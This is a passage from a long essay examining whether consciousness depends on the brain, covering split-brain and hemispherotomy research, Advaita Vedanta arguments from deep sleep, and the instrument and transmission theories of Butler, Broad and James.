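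Researchers have observed something like the last idea in a patient. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed numbers from 2 to 9 to the right hemisphere of a patient called L.B., who named them correctly but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Pinto's group replied that their patients responded equally fast with either hand, which leaves little time for such a strategy. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had years of practice, and that Pinto's group had not reported response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most revealing.

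The newest evidence favours the critics. Bekir and colleagues found the classic pattern in all three of their patients whose connections had been fully cut. Michael Miller, a senior member of the same team, told a conference in March 2026 that some of these patients had repeated Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and showed no sign of unified control (summarised in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, 2026). Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the original findings at the same session, but in his summary he claimed only that cutting the connections "does not necessarily" create two conscious agents, a qualification missing from the original paper. Both sets of results may be sound, because Pinto's patients had lived with the cut for much longer and had more time to learn ways round it.

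Even perfect coordination would not show a single stream of consciousness, since two subjects who had shared a body for decades might become very good at cooperating. De Haan and colleagues suggest a better test. A patient would silently choose among four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, much as Adrian Owen's unresponsive patients imagined tennis. A scanner would then read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If there were two deciders, the choices should often differ. The reviewers agree that, until someone runs this test, the evidence is insufficient to say whether consciousness is split.

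### A centimetre of fibres

One of the German patients, BT, was meant to have a complete cut. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. These fibres normally carry visual information, so the researchers expected BT to be able to compare what he saw on either side of the dot but fail at everything else.

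He failed none of the tests. The table shows how he and the three patients whose connections were fully cut did on two tests of touch. In the first, they pointed to the spot where the examiner had touched a finger, on the same hand or on the other one. In the second, they named an object they were holding.

| Patient | Same hand | Other hand | Named, right hand | Named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
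| TJ (complete cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| NR (complete cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| BT (1 cm spared) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The numbers are small, and NR and BT differ by only one object on naming with the left hand, yet NR counts as disconnected and BT as connected. Pointing with the other hand shows a much clearer difference.

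Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, looked for the same difference in brain activity. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that they scanned six patients at rest, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. In the complete cases, activity in the two hemispheres was no longer synchronised. In BT, a partial case who had lost about 90 per cent of the fibres, the hemispheres were as closely coordinated as in healthy people.

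BT's brain may have needed time to achieve this. He was tested about six years after surgery. Some earlier patients with similar remnants, tested within six months, still had trouble passing information about touch between the hemispheres. All the patients kept their connections below the cortex, so those connections alone were not enough to restore normal performance in patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut.

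Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports integrated information theory, thinks these findings bear directly on consciousness. On that theory, experience belongs to whichever system in the brain is most integrated. As the surgeon cuts, the integration of the whole falls, until severing a few more fibres leaves each hemisphere more integrated than the two together. Koch says one mind then becomes two. The findings fit this prediction, but they fit others too. Santander and colleagues measured coordinated blood flow, not integration as the theory defines it, and a small channel could carry enough information to coordinate two hemispheres whichever theory of consciousness is right. Without patients whose cuts fall between BT's and a complete one, nobody can say whether unity breaks suddenly or fades.

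### Removed and isolated hemispheres

The best argument that both halves of a split brain are conscious comes from people who have only one half. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere, usually from a child whose seizures start there. These patients typically lose sight on the opposite side and much of the use of one hand, but they can still think, talk and describe how they feel, though recovery varies. Doctors can also anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes by injecting a drug. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, take such evidence to suggest that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

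If each hemisphere would be conscious without the other, it seems odd that either should lose experience because the other is still alive beside it. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because an intact brain also contains two hemispheres that could each be conscious alone, yet it seems to have only one stream of consciousness. Someone who accepts the argument has to explain why the connections normally make one subject out of two potential ones, and Koch's theory offers one explanation.

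The argument also assumes that the hemisphere still receives its usual support from the rest of the brain. In an operation called a hemispherotomy, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in place with its blood supply but cut its connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem. Colombo and colleagues studied ten children who had had all or a large part of one hemisphere disconnected in this way. They compared EEG recordings made while the children were awake, before surgery and between about seven months and three years afterwards.

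After surgery, large waves slower than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated cortex. The researchers also measured how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, which tends to be steeper in deep sleep and anaesthesia. It became steeper over the isolated side in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex matched the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the other hemisphere looked awake. That hemisphere had also lost its connections to the opposite side, so the slow waves probably come from losing signals from below the cortex, as they did in Bremer's cats. Both hemispheres keep those signals in a split brain.

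An isolated hemisphere could be what some philosophers and scientists call an island of awareness, which has experiences but can't receive input from the senses or express itself through movement. Colombo and colleagues describe earlier brain-scanning studies that found networks still working in such tissue, including the default mode network, which is active when people daydream. But these networks can also persist under general anaesthesia. In one of the studies, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), the pattern on the scans of two children most resembled that of minimally conscious patients.

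The slow waves make experience less likely but do not rule it out. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people woken from the deepest sleep reported no experience only about 70 per cent of the time. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be awake and conscious while their EEG shows prominent slow waves. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, and suggest testing it with magnetic pulses. Merker and Solms, who locate feeling in the brainstem, would have a different reason to expect no experience there. If the isolated hemisphere does have experience, it would be a case of experience without access, which no interview could uncover.

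### Can an indivisible mind be divided?

Descartes argued in his *Meditations* that the mind must differ from the body because every body has parts and he could find none in himself. He thought that a man who loses a foot loses nothing from his mind. Others have used the same idea to argue for immortality, reasoning that things are destroyed when their parts separate, so something without parts cannot be destroyed in that way.

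If cutting the corpus callosum turns one stream of experience into two, this argument is hard to defend. A defender could say that one soul now has two streams, but then the soul's unity no longer explains why a person's experiences belong together, which was much of the reason for believing that the soul had no parts. Or the surgery might create a second soul, but it seems odd that cutting nerve fibers could do that. The soul might instead stay with the speaking hemisphere, leaving the other without experience. This reply is consistent, but it means denying that TJ felt the object in her left hand, when the only evidence is that she could not say so. Partial unity is even harder for a defender to explain, because something without parts cannot be partly divided.

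All of this depends on there being a second stream of consciousness, which nobody has proved. Physicalism does not require one. Integrated information theory predicts that a complete cut divides consciousness, but de Haan and colleagues point out that recurrent processing theory, another brain-based theory, allows the mind to stay whole even when the brain does not combine its information. So if patients had one undivided consciousness, that would count against some brain-based theories without showing that the mind is something other than the brain.

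### Egnor and O'Leary's reading

In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the journalist Denyse O'Leary argue that evidence from split-brain patients supports belief in a soul. They also cite other evidence, such as people who live normally with much of their brain missing. Like Feser, they follow Aquinas. According to Mind Matters' *How a Split Brain Enables a Unified Mind Still Baffles Us* (2025), Egnor holds that perception is a material power, so a surgeon can split it, and that intellect and will are immaterial and cannot be split.

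Egnor's favourite evidence is a 1986 experiment by Alice Cronin-Golomb. As he describes it in Mind Matters' *Conundrum* (2025), she showed a violin to one hemisphere and an artist's palette, a toilet plunger and a light bulb to the other. Patients easily matched the violin with the palette, because both have to do with art. No part of the brain had seen both, so Egnor infers that something other than the brain had.

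Cronin-Golomb concluded instead that the information crossed beneath the cortex ("Subcortical transfer of cognitive information"). Egnor rejects this explanation, arguing that the surviving routes have only about 1,500 fibres and carry perhaps one bit of information a second. But choosing one picture out of three takes only about 1.6 bits, which could be sent in two seconds even at that rate. Egnor also asks why these routes would carry concepts and not perceptions. Limited capacity would have roughly that effect, since it takes far less information to convey "something to do with art" than to convey what a violin looks like.

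The division between perception and thought does not match the trials either. After the cut, many patients can still make perceptual judgements, such as whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, or whether two dots shown in succession look like one moving dot. But combining two words into one concept can fail. Volz and colleagues describe a patient, J.W., whose left hand drew a bow and arrow after one hemisphere saw "bow" and the other saw "arrow", which looked like a combined thought. When the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. If an immaterial intellect can connect a violin with a palette that no part of the brain has seen beside it, it should also be able to combine "hot" and "dog" into "hot dog".

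Egnor and O'Leary also rely on experiments by Justine Sergent, who reported that patients could combine information shown to separate hemispheres. Some of these findings, including the one about lines, have held up, but others are doubtful. In a 1990 study that Egnor and O'Leary do not cite, Sergent's patients could say which of two digits was higher, but not whether they were the same. Marcel reports that Gazzaniga's group failed to reproduce this, and worked out that a patient who sees only one digit can do well by guessing that the unseen digit is higher if the seen one is 4 or less, and lower if it is 6 or more. This strategy is right 78 per cent of the time for two different digits from 1 to 9. When Marcel telephoned Sergent, she told him she doubted "very much" that her patients were conscious of both sides at once.

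Egnor also argues against the claim that split-brain patients have two minds. In *The Astonishing Fact That Split Brain Patients Reveal* (O'Leary, 2026), he says that when he means to type an A and hits the S key, nobody concludes that he has two minds. Marcel's experiment with the faint light gives him some support, since healthy people are less unified than they suppose. But a typist can recognise the slip and say what he meant to type. The patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" was shown to his right hemisphere. The drawing was not a slip, and Joe had no idea why he had made it.

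Egnor and O'Leary are right that patients seem to be one person in daily life, and anyone who believes in two streams of consciousness has to explain this. Part of the explanation is that the two hemispheres rarely receive different information outside the laboratory. When a patient moves her eyes, both hemispheres receive the whole scene. Both also receive the sound of the same conversations and retain the same memories from before the operation. Two streams with so much in common would seldom conflict. They sometimes do in the first weeks after surgery, when one hand may reach for clothes the patient says she does not want to wear.

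## The reply that only the contents change

A stroke can take away colour vision, and surgery can stop visual information from passing between the brain's hemispheres. Some philosophers accept all such findings but deny that any injury has ever damaged consciousness. In their view, an injury can remove only what appears in consciousness, including memories, thoughts and the sense of being a particular person. They hold that consciousness itself is the fact that these things appear at all. On this view, consciousness is like a cinema screen, which is unharmed when the film breaks and the picture vanishes.

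People who give this reply concede much more than defenders of the instrument theory do. They can accept that every ability on Gennaro and Fishman's list fails when the brain fails, and say that the soul's only role is to be aware.

### The witness

The most developed version of this reply comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy whose best-known teacher, Shankara, probably lived in the eighth century. Advaitins believe that the consciousness in each person, which they call the witness, is identical with brahman, the single reality underlying everything. The witness observes thoughts, choices and memories, just as it observes trees and tables, but it does not think, choose or remember. Those activities belong to a mind that changes with the body.

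The philosopher Wolfgang Fasching thinks the distinction between consciousness and its contents is sound whether or not one believes in brahman. If you look at a glass on a table and then try to attend to your seeing of it, you find only the glass again. Fasching explains that your seeing is the glass's being there for you, not a second object beside it. In *On the Ātman Thesis Concerning Fundamental Reality*, he describes consciousness as an abiding "presence-realm" in which changing contents appear. Redness and pain are among those contents, so a patient who loses them has lost none of what he calls consciousness.

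The Australian philosopher Miri Albahari has defended a similar idea. In *Witness-Consciousness* (2009), she argued that one kind of awareness stays the same whether a person is seeing, hearing or thinking, and that it has a felt character of its own. She goes further in *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?*, which explores the hypothesis that pure consciousness is the underlying nature of every mind and does not depend on anyone's having it. If so, brains depend on consciousness, and injuring a brain could not destroy consciousness. Albahari bases the hypothesis on the reports of mystics from several traditions and asks how the world could be arranged if they were right. She also discusses the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's objection that consciousness, as far as anyone has observed, is found only locally, in people and animals. A philosopher who says that everything rests on "universal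 consciousness" may therefore be using the word for something unrelated to the consciousness we know.

The distinction between consciousness and its contents does not show that consciousness can exist without contents. The loudness of a musical note is different from its pitch, but no note has one without the other. Advaitins therefore need a case in which all the contents disappear and consciousness remains, and they cite sleep as an example.

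### The argument from deep sleep

Shankara's commentary on an ancient scripture, which Swami Mādhavānanda translated in *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad* (1950), includes the remark that we wake from deep sleep remembering that we "slept happily and knew nothing". His argument, extended to injury, has six steps:

1. People wake from dreamless sleep and say that they slept happily and knew nothing.
2. They remember this and do not work it out.
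3. Nobody can remember something without having experienced it.
4. So they were aware during dreamless sleep, although there was nothing for them to be aware of.
5. So awareness can continue when all its contents have gone.
6. Injury removes only contents, so awareness continues after any injury.

The scripture says that the witness never loses its vision in deep sleep, but that there is no second thing for it to see. Shankara's commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras* compares consciousness to light that is invisible as it crosses empty space because it has nothing to fall on. In his *Upadesa Sahasri* (*A Thousand Teachings*), a pupil objects that he has never seen consciousness or anything else in deep sleep. The teacher replies that the pupil is denying only that there was an object to see, not that he was seeing.

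Indian philosophers of the Nyaya school disputed the claim that people remember deep sleep. Thompson (2015), in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, reconstructs their debate with the Advaitins. The Nyaya philosophers held that a person infers on waking that she knew nothing. Similarly, a passenger who nods off on a train may see that she is three stops further on and conclude that she has been asleep, without remembering the sleep. The Advaitins answered that the inference is circular. To infer that she knew nothing, the sleeper would have to know that she had been incapable of knowing, and her only reason for thinking so is that she seems to have known nothing.

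The Advaitins are right that a missing memory is poor proof of unconsciousness, but it does not follow that the sleeper's report is a memory. People often form beliefs by inferences that are not strictly valid, and the passenger can draw hers from a clock and a window. A sleeper who says she slept happily may also be inferring this from how well she feels in the morning.

Ramanuja, a later Vedanta philosopher who rejected Advaita, attacked the argument differently. He held that people remember what they were conscious of unless something powerful, such as the dissolution of the body, wipes out the traces, so having no memory proves that there was no consciousness. Clive Wearing, who forgot each conversation within a minute, is a counterexample. Ramanuja's better objection, in his commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras*, is that a witness must know something, so the idea of a witness that knows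 nothing makes no sense. But he thought that a knowing "I" continues through sleep, indistinctly and without any sense of its place or rank in life.

Shankara's followers sometimes concede that the argument is not decisive. Advaita Vision's *Upadesa Sahasri (Part 33)*, a modern summary of two of his verses, explains that one can infer from the blankness of deep sleep either that consciousness was absent or that it was present with nothing to experience. Reason and experience cannot settle which is true, so the question must be settled by scripture. Someone who does not accept the scripture has no reason from sleep to prefer either inference.

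The sixth step has a separate weakness. Even if awareness continues without contents in dreamless sleep, the sleeper's brain remains alive and active, so that awareness could still depend on it. Saying that injury removes only contents also assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

### Shankara on a blow to the head

In his commentary in *The Vedanta Sutras of Badarayana*, Shankara discusses head injury and compares being knocked out with other states. An opponent suggests that a man stunned by a club is awake but so absorbed in his pain that he notices nothing else, like an arrow-maker intent on his work. Shankara replies that the arrow-maker later says he was aware only of the arrow, while the stunned man says he was "shut up in blind darkness" and conscious of nothing. Shankara adds that the stunned man falls down, while the arrow-maker stays upright.

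Shankara concludes that the state of a man who has been knocked out belongs half to deep sleep and half to death, and calls it "the door of death". The man is not dreaming, because he is altogether unconscious, and he is not dead, because he is warm and breathing. He is not simply asleep either. A sleeper breathes evenly, has a peaceful face and wakes at a gentle touch, but a man who has been knocked out may stop breathing for a long time, tremble and stare, and even another blow will not wake him.

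Shankara could call such a man unconscious without giving up the witness, because he meant that no pleasure, pain or object appears to the man. But this makes his use of reports uneven. He accepts the injured man's statement that he was conscious of nothing as evidence that the man was not awake, but treats the sleeper's similar statement as testimony from a witness who was there all along.

Philosophers of the Vaisheshika school drew the opposite conclusion from these cases. According to Sivananda's *Brahma Sutras*, they argued that the soul cannot be conscious by nature, since it is unconscious in deep sleep or a swoon and becomes conscious only on waking. They believed in souls as firmly as Shankara did. So people who were not materialists accepted the inference from a blow on the head to the loss of consciousness long before brain science.

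### Reports of awareness without content

In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016) argue that it is too simple to assume, as many neuroscientists have, that dreamless sleep is unconscious. In the studies they rely on, researchers woke sleepers up to 12 times a night, often from the same stage of sleep, and asked what had been going through their minds. When woken from the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, people were about equally likely to describe a dream, report no dream, or say they had been dreaming but could not recall anything about it.

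Researchers call the last kind of report a "white dream" and usually put it down to forgetting. Windt and colleagues conjecture that some white dreams may accurately describe a state between unconscious sleep and ordinary dreaming, in which there is experience with almost no content. A sleeper would give the same report after a forgotten dream as after an empty one.

Windt and colleagues count an experience as a dream only if the sleeper seems to be present in a scene, so they class isolated images, thoughts and bodily sensations during sleep as "dreamless" experiences. This is a reason to doubt the default view, but it also weakens Shankara's argument. If people in dreamless sleep often have faint sensations, someone who remembers sleeping happily may be remembering that she was warm and comfortable, which was part of the content of her experience.

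Experienced meditators offer better candidates for awareness without content. Some describe "witnessing" their own sleep, with no images, thoughts or sense of self. Windt and colleagues cite studies in which such meditators had different brain rhythms during non-REM sleep from other sleepers, including more fast gamma activity. They say only that witnessing sleep would be a distinct kind of experience if researchers could establish it rigorously. They also leave open whether people are wholly unconscious for part of the night.

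Meditators report similar states while awake. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* (Josipovic and Miskovic, 2020) describes minimal phenomenal experiences as episodes with little or no content and low arousal. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a leading researcher on these experiences, collected more than 500 reports of pure awareness from meditators in 57 countries for his book *The Elephant and the Blind*. *Is Meditation the Royal Road that Leads to Pure Consciousness?* (Losoncz, 2025) examines his claim that meditation is the best way to study such awareness.

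There are so many reports that it is hard to dismiss the experience as one person's imagination. They do not show how common it is, since people who have never experienced pure awareness have little reason to answer a survey about it. Many respondents have learned from a teacher or a text what to expect. They all describe the state from memory, and it is hard to see what they remember if nothing at all appeared to them.

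Zoran Josipovic, a psychologist at New York University who has practised meditation for more than forty years, describes the state as empty, silent and clear, with feelings of contentment and boundless space. A critic would call these contents, though unusually simple ones. Josipovic replies in *Without birth, without death* (2025) that they are properties of awareness itself, not things it perceives. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "content", and both sides could accept the reports as honest.

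### One experience or the whole state

Neuroscientists make a related distinction when they look for neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with experience. They may look for the correlate of one content, such as the colour red, or the correlate of being conscious at all.

The philosopher John Searle thought that researchers often confused these questions. On what he called the building-block approach, consciousness at any moment consists of separate experiences, such as the red of a flower, the taste of coffee and the sound of the wind, so scientists who could explain one would be close to explaining the rest. Searle preferred the unified-field approach, on which a waking person has a single field of consciousness that each new perception modifies. Suppose scientists found the brain activity that goes with seeing red and produced it in someone who was otherwise completely unconscious.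 On the building-block approach, the person should experience a flash of red and nothing else. Searle doubted this would happen, because he thought only someone already conscious could see red.

If Searle is right, a scan that compares seeing a face with not seeing it shows nothing about why the person is conscious, since she is conscious in both conditions. Researchers would have to compare conscious brains with unconscious ones, but these usually differ in many other ways, such as whether the person is awake. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeatedly waking people from the same stage of sleep and asking whether they had been experiencing anything. In 2017 Francesca Siclari and her colleagues found that people were more likely to report an experience if the slow waves at the back of their cortex had been weaker just before they woke.

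Searle's distinction partly supports defenders of the witness, since strokes that remove colour, motion or faces from experience leave the conscious field in place. But Searle also believed that brain processes cause the whole field. In a definition that Thompson quotes, he says that consciousness lasts until we fall asleep, die or "go into a coma". Separating the state from its contents lets us ask what happens when an injury disrupts the state.

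### What coma adds

Small lesions in the upper brainstem can cause coma, in which colour, sound and memory disappear together rather than one by one. Propofol can have the same effect within a minute. These cases look more like the loss of whatever allows a person to experience anything than the gradual loss of contents from a consciousness that remains.

A defender can reply that the contents all disappear at once because the brain supplies them all, and that the witness remains with nothing to witness. The witness can be compared to light crossing an empty room, which we detect by putting something in its path and seeing it light up. But when we expose someone in a deep coma to a voice, a pinch or a bright lamp, nothing appears to her, as far as anyone can tell. The defender has to add that the brain no longer delivers these things to the witness, and then no test could reveal whether the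 witness is there.

Reports of pure awareness do not help to fill this gap, because they all come from people with working brains. In 2024 Melanie Boly and her colleagues recorded the EEG of long-term meditators during what they called pure presence. The meditators' brains were quieter than when their minds wandered, but they had far less slow-wave activity than in dreamless sleep, so their cortex was awake. Their gamma activity fell, unlike that of the meditators in the sleep studies, so researchers have not found a single EEG pattern for contentless awareness. But neither pattern resembles the nearly flat EEG of deep anaesthesia.

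Researchers who take pure awareness seriously mostly agree that it needs a brain. Metzinger hypothesizes that it is the brain's model of its own alertness. If so, damage to the brainstem's arousal system should end it. Josipovic thinks that it occurs only once there is "some minimal level of arousal or alertness", and accepts that it depends on neural activity, although he leaves open whether it could also exist independently of the brain. Meditators sometimes conclude that one consciousness underlies the whole universe, because everything seemed to be made of it. Josipovic calls this a leap of inference, and points out that even if the floor seems to be made of awareness, falling on it will still hurt.

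Another problem is that if a consciousness had no contents, gave no access to information and left no memory, neither an outside observer nor the person who supposedly had it could tell it apart from no consciousness at all. If there is something it is like to be in this state, such as a bare feeling of presence, then it is an experience, and we can ask whether it depends on the brain, as Metzinger thinks it does. If there is nothing it is like, the state is not phenomenal consciousness, and saying that it survives a coma does not mean that any experience does. On Fasching's account, consciousness is simply the presence of whatever appears, so it is unclear what remains of it when nothing appears.

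### An absence nobody has observed

Defenders answer that nobody has ever observed consciousness to be absent. Rupert Spira, an English spiritual teacher in the Advaita tradition, writes in *changeless presence* that the disappearance of consciousness in sleep is "an uninvestigated belief" and not something we experience. He makes the same argument about surgery and dying in *Consciousness remains the same in deep sleep, anaesthesia and death*. A reader had objected that nobody witnesses pure consciousness without an object, so nobody could know that it continues under anaesthesia.

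Spira is right that nobody can experience being unconscious. But this would be true whether or not consciousness stops, so it cannot be evidence that consciousness continues. Similarly, a refrigerator light is on every time you open the door, but that doesn't show that it stays on when the door is closed.

The defender can also correctly say that an untestable claim may be true. The witness might remain in a patient whose brainstem has been destroyed, just as a brief pain might have occurred and been forgotten before anyone could ask about it. Advaitins add that they are not proposing a hidden object, as a physicist might propose a new particle. They think the burden of proof lies on whoever claims that consciousness stops, because consciousness is the one thing whose existence nobody can doubt. But people have this certainty only about the present, while they are awake and able to consider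 the question. It does not settle whether they were conscious during an operation last year.

We have better reasons for believing some untestable claims than others. People sometimes show pain and later deny it, which gives us some reason to believe in forgotten pain. Nobody has ever had comparable evidence of awareness in a person whose brain had stopped supporting arousal. Anyone who believes in such awareness must rely on scripture or on a metaphysical theory such as Albahari's, according to which the brain itself is an appearance in consciousness.

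Even if the witness survives in a woman in a coma, it is not the person her family would miss. Advaitins do not claim that it keeps her memories or character, and they think it is the same in everyone, including the nurse who looks after her.

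## The reply that the brain transmits or limits the mind

Most people who hope to survive death want to keep a mind that remembers things and cares about people, not just a bare awareness that is the same in everyone. Two theories would allow this kind of survival, and their defenders accept that brain damage has the effects neurologists describe. Writers on both sides of the debate often treat the two as one, although the theories differ on what happens to an injured person.

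On the instrument theory, the mind uses the brain much as a driver uses a car. Brain damage can cut off the mind's information about the world, or its control of the body, but it leaves the mind itself unchanged. A woman with dementia who seems not to recognise her husband still knows who he is but cannot show it. On the transmission theory, also known as the filter theory, she really has lost that knowledge. Her brain does not produce her consciousness, but it shapes or limits what she experiences in this life. Brain damage therefore changes her experience, and only the source of her consciousness stays the same.

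### Eyes as spectacles

Some of the best-known arguments for the instrument theory come from *Of a Future Life*, the opening chapter of the English clergyman Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). A microscope helps a man to see but sees nothing itself, and Butler thought the same was true of the eye. He also argued that a man who loses a leg can walk on an artificial one, so his power to move was never in the leg, and that in dreams we see vividly without using our eyes. He concluded that eyes and limbs are tools, and that losing a tool does not destroy the person who uses it.

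Defenders of the dependence thesis can agree with all of this, because they think that seeing happens in the brain and not in the eye. Butler admitted that he could not trace the process of vision all the way to the power of seeing. His point about dreams also looks weaker now, since the painter Jonathan I. lost colour in his dreams as well as in his sight.

Butler thought that reasoning was even safer than sight because, as far as we know, we need no help from the body to reflect on ideas once we have gathered them. He pointed to people with fatal diseases who keep their memory, reason and affections "even to the last gasp". If a disease can kill someone without first impairing these powers, he saw no reason to think that it destroys them at the moment of death. But a man with bowel cancer may be lucid on his last day because the cancer has not affected his brain. Dementia is also fatal,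 and it damages the powers that Butler thought were safe.

In his remaining argument, Butler directly answered Lucretius, who reasoned that if wine can confuse the mind, something harsher could destroy it. Butler replied that suspending a power is different in kind from destroying it. Sleep and fainting suspend our powers, but we recover them, so we cannot infer that a stronger force of the same sort would destroy them.

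In *Empirical Arguments for Human Survival*, a chapter of a 1925 book, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the example of silver, which disappears when it dissolves in nitric acid. Chemists can get the silver back, which is a good reason to believe that it was there all along. But if someone dissolved silver in a different liquid and nobody could ever recover any, the earlier recoveries would be no reason to think that it had survived this time. In the same way, the fact that people wake from sleep gives us no reason to think that their minds survive death.

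### The television set

Modern defenders often compare the brain to a television set. Gennaro and Fishman, who cite a version by Rupert Sheldrake, explain that the broadcast signal stands for the mind, the set for the brain and the picture on the screen for the person's behaviour. If you pull out a component, the picture may lose its colour or vanish, but the broadcast continues because the set never produced it. On this view, the mind also continues when a stroke impairs someone's speech, and when death ends all their behaviour.

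This is the instrument theory, because the picture stands only for what other people can observe. If it also stood for what the patient experiences, the comparison would support the transmission theory instead. The table shows what each theory and the dependence thesis lead us to expect when brain damage takes away various abilities.

| What the patient loses | Instrument theory | Transmission theory | Dependence thesis |
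|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Her mind is as before | Her mind is as before | Her mind is as before |
| Memory | She remembers but cannot show it | She forgets, though the source may keep a record | She forgets |
| Understanding | She reasons as well as ever, though words may not reach her | She no longer understands | She no longer understands |
| Character | Her feelings are as before but come out wrongly | Her feelings change | Her feelings change |
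| All response | She goes on thinking, cut off from the world | Her experience may stop, but the source continues | Her experience may stop, and nothing continues |

Paralysis does not help us choose between the three views, because all of them fit a patient with locked-in syndrome, who thinks clearly but can move only her eyes. The instrument theory describes her condition exactly, but its defenders have to say that every other patient is in the same position, including those who have lost their memory, understanding or kindness.

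Defenders of the instrument theory also have to say that deep anaesthesia leaves the mind unaffected. If so, a patient should keep thinking during the operation, cut off from her senses, and remember this when she wakes. Yet most patients wake with nothing to report. Someone who thinks experience continues under anaesthesia would normally answer that patients forget it, but defenders of the instrument theory cannot, because forgetting is a change in the mind itself.

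### The man who forgets and the kind man made violent

Broad tested the instrument theory on two imaginary patients. The first can no longer remember certain events after a brain injury. It is hard to believe that he still remembers them and has lost only the power to tell anyone. Some people do lose only that power, but to them it feels quite different from forgetting. If his memories come back, he finds that the contents of his mind have changed, not just his ability to describe them. Broad says that to deny this, we would have to suppose that all such patients are lying.

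Broad considers repairing the theory by saying that the man's general power of remembering is intact, and that the injury hides certain past events from it, as a blindfold hides objects from a man who can still see. But a defender could say the same about every memory the man might lose. His mind would then have the power to remember, but could remember nothing in particular unless the brain allowed it.

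The second patient was cheerful and kind until a head injury made him morose and murderous. On the instrument theory, he is still cheerful and kind, but his brain makes him express his cheerfulness by scowling and his kindness by attacking people with carving knives. Broad points out that if we accept this, we can never know anyone's character. A lifelong philanthropist may be full of malice that some quirk of his brain makes him express by giving money to the poor. A defender can avoid this by saying that the mind has no character of its own, only a general power to express itself in whatever way its body allows. Broad thought that what remained after these concessions was "so abstract and indefinite" that it did not deserve to be called a mind.

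Broad was open to the idea of survival after death. He accepted many findings of the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated telepathy and mediums, and he later became its president. He rejected the instrument theory because it did not fit the ordinary facts about brain injury.

Gennaro and Fishman add that the theory is odd for a dualist to hold. Dualists often argue that the mind must be non-physical because it seems so when we introspect, so it would be strange for them to tell a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her mind is fine when it seems to her that she can no longer think.

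The best defence of the instrument theory is that people can be wrong about their own minds. Patients with anosognosia sincerely deny that an arm is paralysed, so perhaps a patient can be just as wrong in believing that she has lost her memory. But she has good evidence for this belief, because when she tries to recall her wedding, nothing comes. If the memory is intact in her mind, the injury has still changed her mind by leaving her unable to reach part of it. A defender may concede this and say that the mind needs the brain to remember, much as Lycan's dualist needs a calculator for hard sums, but that gives up the instrument theory. The theory fails on the evidence because these patients' impairments are clearly not confined to input and output.

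### Coloured glass and organ keys

In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, the American psychologist and philosopher William James began by asking his audience to accept his opponents' premise that "Thought is a function of the brain" as fully established. He then distinguished three kinds of function.

A kettle has a productive function, because it makes steam. If the brain makes consciousness in the same way, consciousness must end when the brain does. The trigger of a crossbow has a releasing function, because it removes the obstacle holding the bow back but does not supply the force that drives it. Coloured glass has a transmissive function, because it lets through light from elsewhere and colours it. The keys of an organ are also transmissive. They determine which pipes the air escapes through, and so which notes we hear, but they do not make the air.

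James argued that the findings of physiology fit the second and third kinds as well as the first. He imagined that the material world is a veil over a larger consciousness, and that brains are places where the veil is thin. On this picture, much more consciousness comes through when a brain is fully active than in heavy sleep. When the brain dies, that person's stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but its source remains, and the consciousness "might, in ways unknown to us, continue still".

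In a note, James added that consciousness might instead exist beforehand as scattered particles of mind, which brains gather together. This theory would not support a hope of immortality. James quoted W. K. Clifford, who defended the theory and concluded that when the brain's messages break up, the feelings that accompany them break up too.

James replied to the objection that transmission is a fanciful metaphor by arguing that production is no better. Scientists observe only that consciousness changes when brain activity changes, he argued, and nobody can say how a brain would either produce or transmit it. He therefore thought the two theories were, for the purposes of argument, "exactly on a par".

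His own examples suggest otherwise. We know that coloured glass does not make light because we can remove the glass and see the sun, or cover the sun and see the glass go dark although the glass has not changed. We know that a television does not make its programmes because other sets show the same ones and every set goes blank when the transmitter fails. Comparable evidence about the mind would be consciousness without a brain, or a person who lost consciousness while the brain went on working exactly as before. James thought he had something like the first kind, since he believed some reports of mediums who knew things they could not have learned through their senses. Without such reports, we have evidence that consciousness depends on the brain, but no independent evidence of a source outside it.

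### Why a receiver would be so complicated

Keith Augustine, in *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, gives another reason to think the two theories are not on a par. Mental ability generally rises and falls with the complexity of the brain, both within one life and from one species to another. A human being can write far more complicated things than a chimpanzee can on the same typewriter. If the brain were only the mind's instrument, Augustine argues, a better mind would not need a better brain. Gennaro and Fishman similarly ask why a mere receiver should be as complex as the human brain.

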